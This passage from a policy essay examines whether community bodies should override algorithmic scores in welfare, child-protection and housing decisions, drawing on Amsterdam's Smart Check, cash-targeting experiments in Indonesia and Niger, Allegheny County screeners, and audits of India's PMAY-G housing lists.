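3. A membership officer who doesn't sit on the committee checks which tenants are members, and then removes the names.
4. Staff rebuild each file as it stood on the day of the flag, without the score, the department's decision or anything that happened later.
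5. The committee decides each case and records its reasons, the time it took and any missing papers.

The two sides then compare the results with what the department did. Agreeing on the consequences beforehand matters because otherwise either side could explain away an unwelcome result. The thresholds in the next table are only examples.

| What they compare | Result that calls for a change | Change |
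|---|---|---|
| Route | The rule misses any of 60 cases that belong to the Nation | Rewrite the membership test or the trigger |
| Notice | More than one file in ten lacks papers that the committee needs | Require a fuller file |
| Time | The rule would send more cases than the committee can hear | Fund more hearings, or let the committee narrow the trigger |
| Outcome | The committee almost always agrees with staff on one type of case | Let the committee delegate that type if it wishes |

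Sixty cases are enough to find a fairly serious gap. If the rule misses 5% of the Nation's cases, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains none of them is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

The sample has to come from the Nation's own membership list, because the department's records would leave out unrecognised members.

The test would also show how many hearings to fund. If each case takes 45 minutes, for example, a weekly three-hour sitting covers only four. Because the test uses old files, it can reveal a shortage of hearings before tenants are left waiting for an answer.

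Differences in outcome need the most careful interpretation. If the committee would have kept a subsidy that the department ended, that may be a good reason to give the committee such cases, and it can't be a reason to take them away. Some disagreement is also normal in any group of decision-makers. To measure it, two panels from the same Nation could decide 20 of the cases separately. If they disagree in four, a similar rate of disagreement between the committee and the department is little evidence that the two decide differently. Testing whether the committee's decisions are better requires separate experiments.

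In a replay, the committee reads a file that the department wrote and never meets the tenant, although meeting her may be the main advantage of having the committee decide. The committee also can't know how she would have fared under a different decision. In a small community, members may recognise a family even without its name, so the committee should leave out recent or sensitive cases unless the family agrees.

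The share of flags that are wrong also depends on the mix of cases. More than half of the cases in Smart Check's training data had been labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose a model catches 80% of problem applications and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In a sample of 100 that is half problem cases, it flags 40 correctly and five wrongly, so one flag in nine is wrong. Among 1,000 live applications with 70 problem cases, it flags 56 correctly and 93 wrongly, so most of its flags are wrong.

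### When a workshop approves a settled plan

Critics have long argued that participation can make a plan look legitimate without giving participants the power to change it. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that consultation without a share of power is tokenism. Sloane and colleagues applied this criticism to machine learning in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) and warned that companies could use unpaid or powerless participants to improve their image.

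The criticism fits Smart Check quite well. Staff worked on the model for about two years before showing it to the Participation Council. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it. If he was right, the city consulted the council expecting it to say no and not intending to treat that answer as final. Openresearch.amsterdam nevertheless credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in developing a model that the citizens wanted to stop.

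*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists impact assessments but not the council's advice. The entry was written before the results and last changed in September 2025, when it listed the model as out of use. It still includes the claim that Smart Check selects applications better than staff do.

Taking part can still have benefits. The council got age removed from the model, and a boycott might have left it in. Members could also withdraw their support, as they did when they stopped working with the developers after about six months. Reporters could compare the objection in the members' dated letter with what happened later.

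Amsterdam has since addressed part of the problem with a 2024 by-law on participation. The by-law requires a plan that states a clear and achievable purpose, whom the city wants to reach, and how it is trying to include under-represented groups. The plan must also state how much influence participants have, from deciding jointly to only receiving information, according to the text in the city's official gazette (Gemeenteblad, 2024). If such a plan had existed in 2021, members would at least have known that the city was asking for their advice rather than their permission.

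Telling participants honestly how much influence they have doesn't give them more of it, so a workshop on a community's authority needs stronger conditions. The agency should hold the workshop before signing a contract with a vendor, and should put "no system" on the agenda as a real option. If participants advise it to stop, it should publish their advice and a reasoned reply before any pilot begins. The agency shouldn't treat attendance as consent, and it should print objections wherever it advertises the participation. The Māori experts in New Zealand added the condition that researchers should do their reading first and not expect communities to keep teaching them the basics.

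Amsterdam replaced the Participation Council with a new body in January 2025. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) gives the new council six weeks to advise instead of four, an independent chair and much more practical help. The city must have staff write up the members' advice according to their wishes, which saves the volunteers time but means the city words complaints about itself. The new council still only advises, and not on individual cases. As adopted, the by-law also bars former members of the Participation Council from joining, to give other people a turn, so nobody who sat on that council when it opposed Smart Check can advise on the next model as a member of the new one.

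## Whether overriding a score improves decisions

A replay of old cases can show that a community committee decides differently from an agency, but judging whether it decides better also requires a measure of "better." Suppose a village can fund one more cash payment. A formula would select a couple who each live on $1.90 a day, just under a poverty line of $2. The villagers would give the money to a widow who lives on $2.20, because she has nobody to help her if she falls ill.

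If poverty is measured by the $2 line, the villagers have made a mistake. If most people in the village would call the widow poorer than the couple, the formula is wrong. If the village has a right to decide who gets the money, its choice stands even if it is a bad one.

### Four ways to judge an override

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Decisions that a later or separate record shows to be wrong | The record may leave out what people care about |
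| Fairness between groups | Gaps between groups in decisions or errors | A gap can close while decisions get worse for everyone |
| Acceptance | Complaints and answers to surveys | People who got the money tend to like the method |
| Right to decide | Cases in which the authority decided and the agency obeyed | A body can have the right to decide and still decide badly |

Measuring prediction error requires an agreed outcome, even though it looks like the most objective of these measures. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) points out that public agencies define outcomes such as "need" poorly and inconsistently. A person's situation can also improve and collapse several times, which makes it hard to say when help has worked.

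The best evidence on community judgement comes from two experiments in which researchers randomly assigned villages to different ways of choosing who gets cash. Both used a proxy means test, a fixed formula that uses things an official can see, such as a household's roof, to estimate how much the household spends. Neither used the kind of machine-learning model discussed earlier.

### Ranking neighbours in Indonesia

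Indonesia had good reason to look for a better way to choose who received aid. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the money in a large cash programme in 2005–06 went to households that weren't poor, while 47% of poor households got nothing. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of disputes about the lists.

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the government on an experiment in 640 neighbourhoods across three provinces, about 30% of them urban. Each neighbourhood had 54 households on average. The payment was about $3, once, or a little more than a day's wage. The researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of three methods:

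- **Formula (209 neighbourhoods).** Officials visited every home and recorded 49 facts, such as the type of wall and whether the family owned a motorbike. A formula for each district turned the answers into an estimate of spending, and the households with the lowest estimates got the money.
- **Villagers (214).** Residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest by hanging name cards along a string. On average, 45% of households attended, and the ranking took about an hour and 40 minutes.
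- **Hybrid (217).** Residents ranked the households first. Officials then visited those at the poor end, one and a half times as many as there were payments, and the formula chose among them.

Beforehand, a survey company had asked more than 5,700 households about their spending. The researchers counted an error when a household spending less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices, got no money, or when a household spending more than that did. In the table, the figures for the villagers and the hybrid are the formula's result plus each method's estimated effect.

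| Result | Formula | Villagers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly classified | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Very poor households left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Other households wrongly included | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |

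The formula was slightly more accurate than the villagers' method, which put one or two more households on the wrong side of the line in a neighbourhood of 54. The overall difference is statistically weak (significant only at the 10% level), and most of it came from households close to the line. All three methods missed about half of the poor.

The design put the formula at somewhat of a disadvantage. The researchers fixed the number of payments in each neighbourhood, because a ranking shows who is poorest within a neighbourhood but not whether the whole neighbourhood is poor. If the formula could have moved payments to poorer neighbourhoods, it would have outperformed the villagers by about 6 percentage points instead of 3.

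Even so, the choice of method would have made little difference to poverty. In a simulation by Alatas and colleagues, a programme paying about $10 a month cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with either of the other methods, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The villagers' method cost $110 per village, including the value of residents' time, compared with $153 for the formula.

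### A different idea of poverty

Residents' rankings still tracked their neighbours' spending after the researchers accounted for everything in the formula, so residents knew something that the formula left out. This suggests that ignorance of neighbours' spending doesn't explain the villagers' extra errors.

Residents seem to have disagreed with the government about who is poor. At the same level of spending per person, they placed widows about 10 percentile points closer to the poor end of the ranking. They ranked large families as better off, perhaps because people who live together share costs, and did the same for families with influential relatives, possibly because such families can get help in a crisis. They didn't penalise households for spending heavily on tobacco and alcohol, and if anything ranked them as poorer.

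These views were widely shared. The list from the meetings had a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the rankings that residents gave privately before the experiment, compared with 0.51 for the formula's list. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. The meetings' list also agreed better with people's assessments of their own poverty (about 0.45 against 0.34), but less well with measured spending (0.39 against 0.45). Holding meetings in the daytime, when more women came, made no difference to the results.

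People were about as satisfied with the outcome where only a handful of leaders had done the ranking as where residents had met to do it, so knowing that somebody local had decided may have been enough.

The hybrid made about as many errors as the villagers' method and drew more complaints, though an agency might find it the most tempting option because it consults the community and keeps the formula as a check. It was also the opposite of a community override, since the formula determined the final result. Alatas and colleagues suggested trying the reverse, with residents adding very poor households to a list from the formula, but they didn't test it.

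### Higher stakes in Niger

Premand and Schnitzer ran a similar experiment in 318 villages in Niger, reported in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (2018), the working paper behind their 2021 journal article. Much more money was at stake, because each selected household got about $20 a month for two years. They randomly assigned villages to have households selected by a poverty formula, by a second formula meant to identify households at risk of food shortages, or by villagers' rankings.

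In the ranking villages, an assembly chose three five-person committees: one of leaders, one of women who weren't leaders, and one of other residents, both men and women. Each committee ranked the households separately, and the programme averaged the rankings. Staff had already used the poverty formula to remove about 7% of households, the best-off, so this method also relied on the formula a little.

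About 85% of the surveyed households were below the national poverty line, and the programme could pay 43%. Of the households the poverty formula selected, 93% were poor, compared with 85% of the committees' choices. On this measure, the committees did no better than a lottery. But they chose households with fewer possessions, less livestock and smaller food stocks than those they passed over. On other measures, such as income and child malnutrition, the committees and the formula chose similar households.

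The committees also had a weaker claim to represent local opinion than the Indonesian meetings did. Neighbours had ranked 62% of the households the committees chose among the poorest 43% of households, compared with 59% of those the poverty formula chose.

The researchers went back to 162 of the villages three to five months after payments began. They found that 89% of people were satisfied or very satisfied with how the programme had chosen recipients, with no clear difference between methods. Getting the money mattered more than the method, as 94% of recipients wanted the programme to use the same method again, compared with 71% of everyone else. People who got nothing were 7% more likely to want the poverty formula again than the committees, and 11% more likely to want the food formula again.

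An agency that measures acceptance mainly by asking recipients will find that almost any method is popular. In a routing agreement, it is better to ask the people the community authority turned down.

### Where the two experiments agree

In both countries, the formula was modestly better at finding households with low spending. Premand and Schnitzer add that lack of money excluded far more people than any selection method did. Even a perfect list in Niger would have left out 49% of the poor, because the programme could pay only half the households that needed help.

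People in the Niger and Indonesia experiments preferred different methods. The larger payments in Niger may have made people more suspicious of a committee, or the open meetings in Indonesia may have made the process easier to trust. The villages differed in too many ways to identify the reason. Local involvement doesn't always prevent conflict in Indonesia either. Premand and Schnitzer cite a study by Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah, who found that a programme there combining local selection with a formula led to more crime and weaker community ties.

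Accuracy also depends on which kind of hardship a programme is meant to address. *How to Target Households in Adaptive Social Protection Systems?* simulated several methods with data from Niger. A proxy means test was better at finding people who are poor year after year, while household economy analysis, a method that aid agencies use, was better at finding people who are temporarily short of food. In the experiment in Niger, the formula was also somewhat more likely than the committees to miss households that had suffered more droughts, illnesses or similar shocks. The formula relies on features such as the type of roof, which do not change right after a shock such as the death of the main earner.

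In Togo, Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) trained a machine-learning model on mobile-phone records to choose recipients of emergency cash during the pandemic. The model missed fewer poor people than choosing by region would have, but possibly more than a formula based on a full household survey. They didn't compare the model with villagers' rankings, so their study can't show whether villagers would have corrected its mistakes.

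### Villagers who could correct the list

In the Niger experiment, the programme presented the list to the village after the selection, whichever method had produced it, and residents could correct it. This was the part of the experiment closest to an override. Residents approved more than 99% of the names.

The three methods produced different lists, and villagers approved nearly everything on all of them, so their approval doesn't show that the lists were right. Field staff reported that people tended not to disagree with a list they were shown. This may partly be the deference to machines that Green described among officials, but villagers also deferred to their own committees' lists. A simpler explanation is that objecting means publicly telling a neighbour that she shouldn't get $20 a month.

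A power to correct a finished list, like the one India gives its village assemblies, can therefore change almost nothing in practice. The Indonesian villagers started from scratch and produced a noticeably different list from the formula's. This further supports letting a community authority decide before it sees the agency's result.

### How much favouritism there was

To test the common worry that local leaders will favour their relatives, Alatas and colleagues limited half of the meetings to at most seven people, whom the neighbourhood head chose. These small meetings led to about as many errors as the open ones.

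Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get the payment under the villagers' method than under the formula, whatever their actual spending. Where only leaders attended the meetings, the gap was only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. Facilitators reported that a few people dominated the discussion in only 15% of meetings. The meetings didn't appear to shut out ethnic minorities, since attendees ranked minority households as slightly poorer than others with the same spending, which made those households more likely to be paid.

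The results in Niger were less reassuring. Premand and Schnitzer compared committee members' households with others that had similar living standards.

| Ranking | Extra chance of selection for committee members' households |
|---|---|
| Women's committee | No clear advantage |
| Leaders' committee | 14 percentage points |
| Mixed committee of non-leaders | 20 percentage points |
| Average of all three | 8 percentage points |

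Ordinary residents favoured themselves at least as much as the leaders did, so keeping leaders off a panel wouldn't have prevented this. Members' relatives had no clear advantage. Combining the rankings from three committees removed much of the benefit to members, because a member could raise her own household's position in only one of them.

The remaining effect was small for the village as a whole. Committee members' households made up about 12% of a typical village. In a village of 100 households, an advantage of 8.2 percentage points for 12 of them redirects about one payment out of 43:

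12 × 0.082 ≈ 1

Losing that payment would have cost the family about $480, though, and they might have to face the committee member every day. Suspicion was also much more common than the numbers alone would justify. Of the people surveyed, 48% thought committee members might try to benefit themselves, which may help explain why people who got nothing preferred a formula.

The amount of money at stake probably explains part of the difference between the countries. An Indonesian resident could gain $3 by cheating and had only one chance to learn how. Alatas and colleagues warn that people might get better at manipulating the process over time. Scores have the same problem. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that people had manipulated scores in Colombia's Sisbén, and the practice grew after local officials learned how the formula worked.

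In Niger, each committee on its own was also much more likely to leave out a poor household that few neighbours knew. Averaging the three rankings removed this effect, presumably because somebody on one of the committees usually knew the family. A community authority with members in distant cities would probably have the same problem on a larger scale, and adding a second panel from the same village won't help if nobody on either panel has met the person.

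A panel member could leave the room when her own household comes up, although neither experiment tested this. Families could also ask for a panel from another part of the community. Shorter sittings may help too, because in Indonesia the last household to be ranked was about 6 percentage points more likely than the first to be wrongly included or excluded. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the evidence of fatigue in Niger was weaker.

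### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

Villagers in these experiments mostly ranked people from scratch. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County had a harder job in one respect, because they saw an algorithm's estimate and had to decide whether to follow it.

The tool is a machine-learning system trained on reports to the county between 2010 and 2014. It scores each call from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will enter foster care or that someone will report the family again. If the predicted risk of foster care is high enough, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and a worker who wants to close the case without an investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

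After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. Showing workers wrong scores on purpose, as an experiment, would have been unethical. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what workers did up to December 2017. Their data covered 11,802 calls, including some from before the tool was introduced, and excluded calls that the county was legally required to investigate.

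Workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, but they shifted their attention towards families with high scores. They still used their own judgement. Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest, so they had evidently noticed something that the displayed score missed.

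Workers were less good at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they only partly corrected for the mistakes. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount a score that was too high. For families, a false alarm is the more worrying error because it can lead to an investigation for no good reason.

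The investigations that workers added on their own judgement seem to have been worthwhile. When they investigated a call whose score of 11 to 15 was too low, the county accepted the family for services more than half the time, compared with 15% for other calls in that range. However, this again judges one county decision, to investigate, by another, to accept the family for services.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers caught errors because they had other information. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the correct records in the county's database. They had also screened calls for years without a score. An employee who has never worked without one might do worse.

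The study can't show whether workers were right about the children. A "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the model should have produced, but a correctly calculated score could also be wrong about a family. The fault also changed most scores only slightly. The county introduced a new version of the model in late 2018, so these results describe workers' use of the older one.

### Overrides and racial gaps

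The same data show that racial disparities changed little when the county began using the tool. The county investigated a slightly smaller share of calls about Black children than before, and a slightly larger share of calls about white children.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, compares about four years of workers' decisions in Allegheny County with what would have happened if the county had simply followed the tool. Following the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 9% in the workers' actual decisions. In interviews, workers said they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for what the tool couldn't take into account.

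*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that call screeners reduce the bias of a tool meant to help them. But the tool never decided alone, so the 20% racial gap is hypothetical. A smaller gap also doesn't show that workers investigated the right families, because they could have narrowed it by overlooking Black children in danger or by visiting white families needlessly.

In a field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), giving child-protection workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. A low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

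These results are compatible, because workers can be fairer than the tool alone and also fairer with the tool than without it. Evaluators therefore have to state which comparison they are making. "The override reduced bias" could mean that decisions were less biased than the software's would have been, or less biased than the agency's were before it bought the software, and only one of these might be true.

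A gap between groups is even harder to interpret when a community authority makes the decisions. If a First Nation's panel places more children with relatives than the province does, placement rates will differ between its members and everyone else. That difference may simply reflect the Nation's own law, which the agreement was supposed to respect. Comparing families within the Nation, such as those from different clans or those who live in the city, would better test whether the panel is fair.

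### What carries over to a community authority

People can correct a score's errors if they have local information. Allegheny's workers had the call and the database, and Indonesian villagers had known their neighbours for years. A panel that receives only a score and a one-page summary from the agency has very little to correct the score with. It needs the underlying records, time to read them, and preferably a conversation with the family.

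Call screeners, however, are trained county employees who handle many cases and answer to a supervisor, and they don't represent a community. Elders may know that a grandmother's house is safe but know much less about what a particular bruise means. They may also override a score because their own law gives a relative the first claim to care for a child. A study that used the agency's decisions as labels would count that as an error.

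The villages are an imperfect comparison too. The Indonesian neighbourhoods in the experiment were administrative units with elected or appointed heads, and they were not chosen for having treaties or legal systems of their own. The government decided how many households could be paid, and the villagers chose which ones. The experiments also concerned cash. Ranking 54 households in an evening is very different from deciding whether one child goes home, and favouritism that redirects one payment in 43 would be intolerable if it changed where a child lived.

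None of these studies tested a community body with binding power to override a machine-learning score. A proper test would randomly assign eligible cases so that the community body saw the score before deciding some and decided the others without it. The two sides would agree beforehand on what counts as a good result, such as a tenant still being housed a year later. The community body would have to decide every case, so that nobody lost the right to its decision for the sake of research.

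The results could help an authority choose its procedures, but they don't determine what it has jurisdiction over. For example, a tribe might reasonably choose to use a formula itself if the formula made fewer errors. Favouritism is a separate problem because it wrongs a particular member. That member needs an appeal to people who weren't on the first panel, whatever the panel's overall error rate.

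## Auditing whether the community step took place

Before judging whether a community decides better than a formula, evaluators need to check that the community decided at all. According to official figures, village assemblies in the Indian state of Odisha proposed removing 1.43 million households from a computer-generated list for housing grants. Government auditors checked 72 village councils and found no evidence that the assemblies there had approved any inclusion or deletion.

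The list belongs to India's rural housing programme, Pradhan Mantri Awaas Yojana – Gramin (PMAY-G). Its software ranks households by fixed rules, not with a trained model. An auditor would need much the same records for either kind of system.

### How a household gets onto the waiting list

PMAY-G began in 2016. It pays a family ₹120,000 (roughly $1,400) to build a permanent house, or ₹130,000 in hilly and other difficult areas. The first lists came from a 2011 census of living conditions, and a household had to pass through five steps:

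1. Software picked out households that had no home, or that lived in at most two rooms with walls and a roof of materials such as mud or thatch. It dropped those that met any of 13 exclusion tests, such as owning a refrigerator.
2. It ranked the rest within each village council's area, with separate lists for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, minorities and others. Homeless households came first, then those with the fewest rooms. Some groups, such as freed bonded labourers, had priority, and a deprivation score helped to order the others.
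3. The Gram Sabha, an assembly of the area's registered voters, checked the list. It could delete a household if the census facts were wrong or if the family had since built a permanent house or moved away for good. It could change the order if it recorded its reasons. It could also write down eligible households that the computer had missed.
4. The council publicised the result for at least seven days, and people had 15 days to complain about a wrongful deletion or a changed rank. An official investigated and reported to an appellate committee. In Odisha, this consisted of the district's chief administrator or a nominee, another official and at least one person from outside government.
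5. After the committee had ruled, the government published a final Permanent Wait List. Each year, officials should take that year's recipients from the top.

The assembly's legal position varies by area. In Scheduled Areas, which have large tribal populations, a 1996 Act makes the assembly responsible for selecting the beneficiaries of anti-poverty programmes. Uttar Pradesh has no Scheduled Areas, but two of the districts that auditors sampled in Odisha, Mayurbhanj and Nabarangapur, lie wholly within them. If an assembly there never sees the list, it cannot use a power that Parliament gave it.

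### What the auditors checked

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India audits the central and state governments and reports to their legislatures. The table compares two of its audits, *Implementation of Pradhan Mantri Awaas Yojana* (2025), on Uttar Pradesh, and the earlier *Performance Audit on the Implementation of the Pradhan Mantri Awaas Yojana-Gramin*, on Odisha.

| | Uttar Pradesh | Odisha |
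|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2017 to March 2023 | April 2016 to March 2021 |
| Districts | 19 of 75 | 8 of 30 |
| Blocks (subdivisions of a district) | 56 | 24 |
| Village councils | 280 | 72 |
| Recipients whose houses auditors inspected | 2,178 | 864 |

In both states, the auditors compared office records with data from AwaasSoft, the programme's software, and then visited houses with local officials. In Odisha, they also read at least 20 case files for each council and surveyed three people without grants in each area. In Uttar Pradesh, they visited only recipients, so they could not find families left off the list this way. The evidence about those families comes from paperwork and later surveys.

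### Assemblies that could remove names but not add them

In April 2016, the central ministry told Uttar Pradesh that assemblies could record names to add and send them to a local official. The state published its final list of 1.45 million households the next month. When auditors later asked for the assemblies' lists of omitted households, they found that 18 of the 19 districts had not prepared any. The remaining district said its block offices had prepared lists, but the three blocks the auditors checked there said they had not.

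A 2017–18 survey then found 4.39 million eligible households missing from the list, about three times as many as were on it.

The state's replies to the auditors are hard to reconcile. It said that the lists of omitted households existed, but also that the census had covered everyone, so the question of adding names did not arise. The second claim is difficult to believe, given that a survey found 4.39 million more. Its most useful reply was that the central government had not provided an option to add names when the assemblies met. The programme's framework also did not provide for additions in the first year, although it instructed assemblies to write the names down.

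Suppose the computer lists 100 households in a village. Ten have since built brick houses, and 15 families in mud huts are missing from the list. The assembly can only remove names, so even a diligent one can cut the list to 90 but cannot add the 15 families.

The assembly's decisions were therefore binding for removals but only advisory for additions. Even later, an addition needed a recommendation from the appellate committee and the state, then approval from the central government. An auditor who reads only the rules could easily miss this, and would do better to log in as the community's representative and try to add a test case.

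### Who removed the names

A second survey, in 2018–19, did lead to additions. *Identification and Selection of Beneficiaries*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's Uttar Pradesh audit, gives the state's count of what happened to the households.

| Stage | Households |
|---|---|
| Identified in the survey | 3,364,361 |
| Rejected | 237,343 |
| Verified by the appellate committee | 3,113,603 |
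| Excluded after the assembly checked again | 885,074 |
| Added to the waiting list | 2,228,529 |

About 13,400 households drop out between the second and third rows without explanation. Another state record put the number of households identified at 5.43 million, rather than 3.36 million. The auditors concluded that the survey process had excluded most of the households it identified, but this is true only if the larger figure is used, because the waiting list included 41% of 5.43 million households, or 66% of 3.36 million.

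On these figures, assemblies removed 28% of the households that the appellate committees had verified (885,074 of 3,113,603). The removals may reflect district officers' decisions as well as vigorous use of community power, because an assembly checked a household again when an officer sent the case back ("remanded" it). In October 2023, the state's rural development commissioner told the central government that many eligible households had been wrongly remanded or deleted for reasons such as a duplicate job card (the document a family uses to get paid work under a separate public scheme).

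In the 19 districts, 18,783 eligible households on the list got no grant because the software showed their job card as already in use. In 2021, state and central officials decided that such households could be remanded. The 28% may therefore include cases that resulted from job card conflicts rather than from the assembly's decision.

The central government closed the option to add names again after the survey. By then, three of the sampled districts knew of another 4,884 eligible households and had not acted to include them. The state said it would add such households when the option reopened.

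In one case, auditors helped a group of families get approval for houses. In Maharajganj district, 164 eligible households without land had been listed in the programme since 2016–17, but the state did not give them land until 2023. By then, the software no longer accepted approvals from their list. After the auditors raised the matter, the state asked the central government to reopen approvals, and 162 of the families had been approved by September 2024.

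### Odisha's missing approvals

In Odisha, the computer-generated list contained 4.17 million households. According to AwaasSoft, assemblies found 2.75 million of them eligible and proposed deleting the other 1.43 million. By March 2021, the waiting list contained 1.89 million households, 859,000 fewer than the assemblies had supposedly found eligible.

The state replied that it had removed households only with the assemblies' approval. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India rejected this because neither the sampled assemblies nor the appellate committees in the sampled districts had any record of the approval. None of the sampled assemblies had discussed the ranked lists. The state's totals may show only what somebody entered in the software as an assembly's decision. Officials had also deleted 10,852 households by mistake because the households shared a name with somebody ineligible.

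According to official figures, Odisha's assemblies also identified 1.23 million eligible households that the computer had missed. By March 2021, the waiting list included none of them. The central government had extended its deadline for additions four times, to 7 March 2019, and refused the state's request for a further extension. Odisha then gave up an allocation of 527,000 houses because its list had too few eligible households in the right categories.

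A household's rank on the list is meant to determine how long it waits. In all 24 sampled blocks in Odisha, officials approved some households ahead of others with higher priority. In two blocks, several households shared a rank, including three ranked 43 in one village. The state said officials had passed over families who had no land or were under investigation. That could explain some cases, but the auditors didn't accept it as a full explanation because as many as 86% of approvals broke the order.

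Uttar Pradesh was harder to check, because 17 of its 19 sampled districts had never prepared the annual list of who was next, and the other two gave no information. The state said it had approved houses from the permanent list and painted that list on village walls, so people knew their position on it.

### Audits by the villagers

The programme's rules also require a social audit in every village council's area at least once a year. In a social audit, trained local people check official records against what they find in the village, and a public assembly discusses the results.

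Uttar Pradesh held social audits in 3% of its village councils in 2017–18 and 74% in 2022–23, with none in 2020–21 because of the pandemic. The audits raised 592,871 issues over the six years, and officials had closed only 47% of these by October 2024. In Odisha, none of the 72 sampled councils had held a social audit.

A complaints website is a poor substitute for social audits. The Ministry of Rural Development's *Transparency under Pradhan Mantri Awas Yojana* (2025), an answer to a question in parliament, counts 2,486 complaints about irregularities and misuse of funds on the national portal between April 2016 and July 2025. The government had resolved 2,445 of them. Uttar Pradesh's social audits alone raised over 200 times as many issues in fewer years. Many of those issues were probably minor, and the two counts cover different things, but people seem much more likely to report a problem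 to somebody who comes to the door.

The Government of Jammu and Kashmir's *Conduct of Social Audit of PMAY-G scheme* (2023) sets unusually detailed rules for these audits. Officials must hand over the census list, the computer-generated ranking, the assembly's resolutions and the final list at least 15 days beforehand. Nobody involved in running the scheme, including the elected village head, may chair the assembly. The people present choose the chair, who in Scheduled Areas can be the traditional head of the village. The first item on the agenda is what officials did about the previous audit's findings. Officials then have 15 days to correct new problems and 30 days to report what they did.

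These rules would suit a community authority in most respects, but they have two weaknesses. First, the questionnaire is only for people who already have a grant. Auditors must also hold group discussions about families wrongly left out, but these may miss a family with few friends in the village. Second, the auditors' funding comes from the administrative budget of the scheme they are auditing.

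### The current survey

In 2024, the central government extended PMAY-G to 2029, with a target of 20 million more houses, and states began another survey. According to the Ministry of Rural Development, families can now enter their own details in an app instead of waiting for a surveyor. This could help people whom both the census and the assembly missed, provided they have a suitable phone and can pass the app's face recognition and identity checks.

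The ministry also reports using a machine-learning model to detect fraud, and image-recognition software to find features such as doors and roofs in photographs of finished houses. Its answer includes no results for either tool and no rule for referring flagged households to the assembly. If a flag can delay a family's grant, the assembly should at least know about it before deciding whether the family is eligible.

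### Seven records for each case

An auditor of any community authority must be able to follow a case from the rule that selects it to the result for the person. This requires seven records, and the Indian audits found problems with all seven.

| Record | Equivalent in PMAY-G | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Case eligible for routing | A household on the computer's list, or an eligible one missing from it | No lists of missing households in 18 districts of Uttar Pradesh |
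| Notice sent | The ranked list, placed before the assembly | No discussion of it in Odisha's sampled assemblies |
| Reply | The assembly's resolution | No evidence of approvals in the same assemblies |
| Decision | Keep, delete, move or propose a household | Totals in the software without supporting resolutions |
| Reasons | The ground for deletion or a new rank | Eligible households excluded over job-card numbers |
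| Change to the output | The Permanent Wait List | None of the 1.23 million proposed households added in Odisha |
| Final action | Approval and payment | Approvals out of order in all 24 blocks in Odisha |

Each record needs a date and the name of whoever made it. The reply, decision and reasons should come from the authority itself, as signed minutes or through a login that the agency's staff can't use. Otherwise an official can record an assembly's approval even if the assembly never met.

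The records also have to identify the person. In 11 districts of Uttar Pradesh, the state approved grants for 572 households whose names appeared in the software as blanks, question marks or unreadable symbols. The state said that the Hindi names had not transferred properly and that officials had identified the families from their ID numbers and the village register. That may well be right, but only one district could produce any supporting papers, and those were just a list of names. In Odisha, auditors found 13 cases in which the ID belonged to a household on the list but the money went to somebody else.

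Records of the final action are the easiest to get wrong, because the agency is reporting on its own work. AwaasSoft listed 2,079 of the houses auditors visited in Uttar Pradesh as complete, but 77 of them were not. Official data recorded a water supply for 71% of the programme's houses in the 19 districts, but only 11% of the houses auditors visited had piped drinking water. An audit of a housing committee's decisions should therefore include calling some tenants to ask whether they still have their subsidy.

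### Routing, override and compliance rates

The seven records make it possible to calculate three rates:

routing rate = cases that reach the authority in time / cases it has the right to decide

override rate = decisions that replace the system's output / all the authority's decisions

compliance rate = decisions the agency carries out on time / all the authority's binding decisions

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the agency sent 720 notices in time and the authority decided 504 cases. The routing rate is 72%. Suppose the authority replaces the system's output in 50 of the 504 cases, an override rate of about 10%. The agency carries out all 454 decisions that agree with the system, but only 20 of the 50 overrides. Its compliance rate is

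(454 + 20) / 504 ≈ 94%

But the rate for overrides alone is only 40%. Agencies should report this figure separately, because complying with a decision they were going to make anyway takes no effort.

Separate figures for each kind of override are also useful. If the official totals for Odisha are right, assemblies proposed 1.43 million deletions, and the waiting list ended up 2.29 million households shorter than the computer's list. Assemblies also proposed 1.23 million additions, but the list gained none. A single compliance rate would hide that officials removed more households than the assemblies proposed and added fewer.

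### What a low override rate can mean

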